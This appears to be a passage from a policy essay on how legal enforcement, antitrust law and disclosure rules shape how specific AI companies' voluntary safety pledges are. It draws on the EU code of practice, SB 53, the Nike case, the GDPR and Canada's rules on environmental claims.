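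Whether stronger enforcement leads companies to keep their promises or to make fewer depends mostly on how much control they have over the result. A company can make sure that it publishes a report on release day, so a penalty for not doing so will probably produce more reports. But no developer can be sure that its models will never break into another company's systems. Strict liability for that promise might lead companies to test more carefully, but it would also give them a good reason to stop making it.

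Customers may also value a promise more when they know somebody will enforce it, which would give companies more reason to make specific promises. A bank choosing between two AI models, for example, has little reason to pay extra for a promise that the developer can break without penalty.

Government pressure has a different effect in the example. If a company expects 5 worth of trouble from officials for signing nothing, both pledges become more attractive relative to not signing, by the same amount. The company is more likely to sign something, but it still prefers the vague pledge to the specific one. Officials who want specific promises have to bargain over the text, and a White House that mainly wants a signing ceremony may not do so.

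### Meta, xAI and the Paris Call

At first sight, Meta's record fits the theory that stronger enforcement makes companies promise less. It accepted the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, which no regulator could enforce directly, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which is backed by a regulator. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

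Refusing to sign left Meta with the same duties under the Act and the prospect of extra scrutiny, so legal risk explains the refusal only if Meta thought the code's extra promises were riskier than the scrutiny. Politics is at least as good an explanation. Meta was campaigning against the EU's approach to AI, and Kaplan cited the many large European companies that had asked for a delay. Meta had also released the weights of many of its models, which makes it harder to control what happens to them.

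xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. This is awkward for a theory that companies avoid demanding promises, because the safety chapter is the longest and requires the most work. Copyright is where developers face the most private lawsuits, however, and a signed promise about training data might help the other side. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had also supported California's failed safety bill, SB 1047, so the company may simply have meant what it said.

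Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the full code, although it is far more detailed than any summit pledge and the Commission can consider their commitments when it sets a fine. The AI Act would have applied to them even if they hadn't signed. Google signed despite public complaints that the code could slow AI in Europe.

The Paris Call is harder to interpret. The theory would predict that careful company lawyers add qualifications such as the "where appropriate" in its promise on outside evaluation. But governments signed it too, and diplomats add phrases like that to almost everything. Fear of a lawsuit is a weak explanation for why Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI didn't sign, since the wording left developers plenty of room and all four had just signed the White House Accord, with its much riskier promise about hacking. The companies don't seem to have explained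 their decision publicly. Perhaps they disliked the Paris Call's sentence on strict compliance with national standards, or saw no reason to join when the United States hadn't.

### Lessons from Nike, privacy policies and climate pledges

Other industries have had longer to react to lawsuits over their promises. After losing to Marc Kasky in the California Supreme Court in 2002, Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report. Nike was then asking the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, and the unpublished report helped its case, so the decision is not clear evidence that liability causes silence. In 2005, two years after settling, Nike published a new report along with the names and addresses of more than 700 factories, even though the California ruling still stood.

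Privacy policies offer a larger sample. Thomas Linden and colleagues compared more than 6,000 of them from before and after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018 and allows very large fines. The policies became longer and covered more of what companies did with data. On average they also became more specific, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts, though some covered more topics in vaguer terms. The law punished false statements but also required companies to tell people particular things, so they couldn't respond by deleting their policies. The study is therefore better evidence about penalties combined with a duty to publish than about penalties alone.

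Canada came closer to testing the effect of penalties alone. In June 2024 it began requiring companies to support environmental claims about their business using internationally recognised methods, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for violations. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the law. The following year Royal Bank of Canada dropped a target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, partly because of the new rules. In its November 2025 budget the government proposed removing parts of the law, saying some companies had slowed or reversed their environmental efforts.

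These examples probably show companies promising less because of enforcement, but some of the lost promises may not have been worth keeping. Canada's competition authority was already investigating the Pathways Alliance's advertising, and the group opposed the law, so it had legal and political reasons to make its withdrawal dramatic. Royal Bank admitted problems with how it had measured its progress. If a bank can't show that it is meeting a target, the public may be better off without the announcement. It is more worrying when a company that was making real progress stops talking about it or stops trying, and outsiders can rarely tell which has happened.

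Nobody has yet run a good test of whether stronger enforcement makes AI companies promise less. One way to test this would be to compare the safety frameworks that developers published before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### Promising together

Antitrust law creates a different risk, which grows when rivals make a promise jointly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that lose a private lawsuit pay three times the damages. An agreement to run the same safety test before release is probably defensible, but one not to train models above a certain size would limit what competitors can sell, and courts are very suspicious of such limits.

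Good intentions wouldn't necessarily help in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A government invitation isn't a complete defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme. Companies that agreed at the White House to slow down development could be in a similar position under the next president.

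Antitrust concerns have already broken up one set of voluntary pledges. In May 2023, Republican attorneys general wrote to members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a UN-backed group of insurers with joint climate goals, suggesting that the alliance might violate antitrust law. Many of the largest members left within weeks.

AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can agree on limits to development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want this while also asking Washington for more safety regulation. The Justice Department had a similar suspicion in 1969, when it accused American carmakers of delaying pollution controls through an agreement to cooperate on them. The carmakers settled without admitting this. Leading AI developers could similarly use a joint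 limit to protect themselves from newer rivals.

Still, a company might sincerely want to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as taking roughly this position. Such a company would most like to make a promise that is conditional on its competitors making it too, but its lawyers would worry about that kind of promise. The same worry may be one reason the Seoul signatories each set their own risk thresholds.

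Companies might also be able to coordinate without an exemption from Congress. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state could authorise companies to coordinate on safety. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state would need a clear policy of replacing competition and would have to actively supervise the companies. Supervision might be difficult for a state with few AI experts, but it would let the public hold somebody other than the companies responsible for the agreement.

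### How could pledges stay specific?

The most direct remedy is to require every large developer to publish which tests it ran, who ran them and what they found, so that no company can reduce its legal risk by saying nothing. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already do some of this. But companies may fill their documents with harmless generalities, so a legislature would have to specify the contents in some detail and update those requirements as testing improves. It would also have to respect the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined things like hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to state the date of a safety test would be much easier to defend than one to explain a company's views on acceptable risk.

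Companies would also be more willing to make specific promises if they could change them openly. A law could protect a developer that announces a change before it takes effect, gives its reasons, and keeps the old promise for any model already released or advertised. In the earlier example, this would lower the chance of breach without making the wording vaguer. SB 53 is more lenient, since it gives a company 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish it. But any such protection helps a company that drops a test because it is expensive as well as one that drops it because it doesn't work. Requiring advance notice would at least give customers and journalists time to object.

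Outside audits make a broken promise harder to hide, which makes a kept promise more valuable. But they are expensive, and few people both understand frontier models well and don't depend on the developers for work. Auditing a company only against its own promises also gives it another reason to promise little, so audits need a common minimum standard. The minimum standards that the White House plans for the accord could provide one, if they are demanding enough.

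Finally, governments could write safety promises into their contracts. A federal agency that buys an AI model could require outside testing before each major update and cancel the contract if the developer skips it. A developer that knowingly lied about the testing to get paid could also owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department has used that law against contractors that allegedly misstated their cybersecurity, including Aerojet Rocketdyne, which paid $9 million to settle in 2022.

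Private customers can do something similar. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Spencer Fane advised companies that depend on AI models to specify in their contracts who pays if a provider breaks its commitments to regulators. A hospital whose contract made Anthropic liable could recover its losses if Anthropic broke its promises to Commerce and the government took the model away again, even though the hospital had no part in those promises.

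Government contracts bind only companies that want the business, and the government chooses what to ask for. It can use its spending to make developers promise more testing, or to make them drop a safeguard it finds inconvenient. Anthropic, for example, wanted its Pentagon contract to restrict what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.
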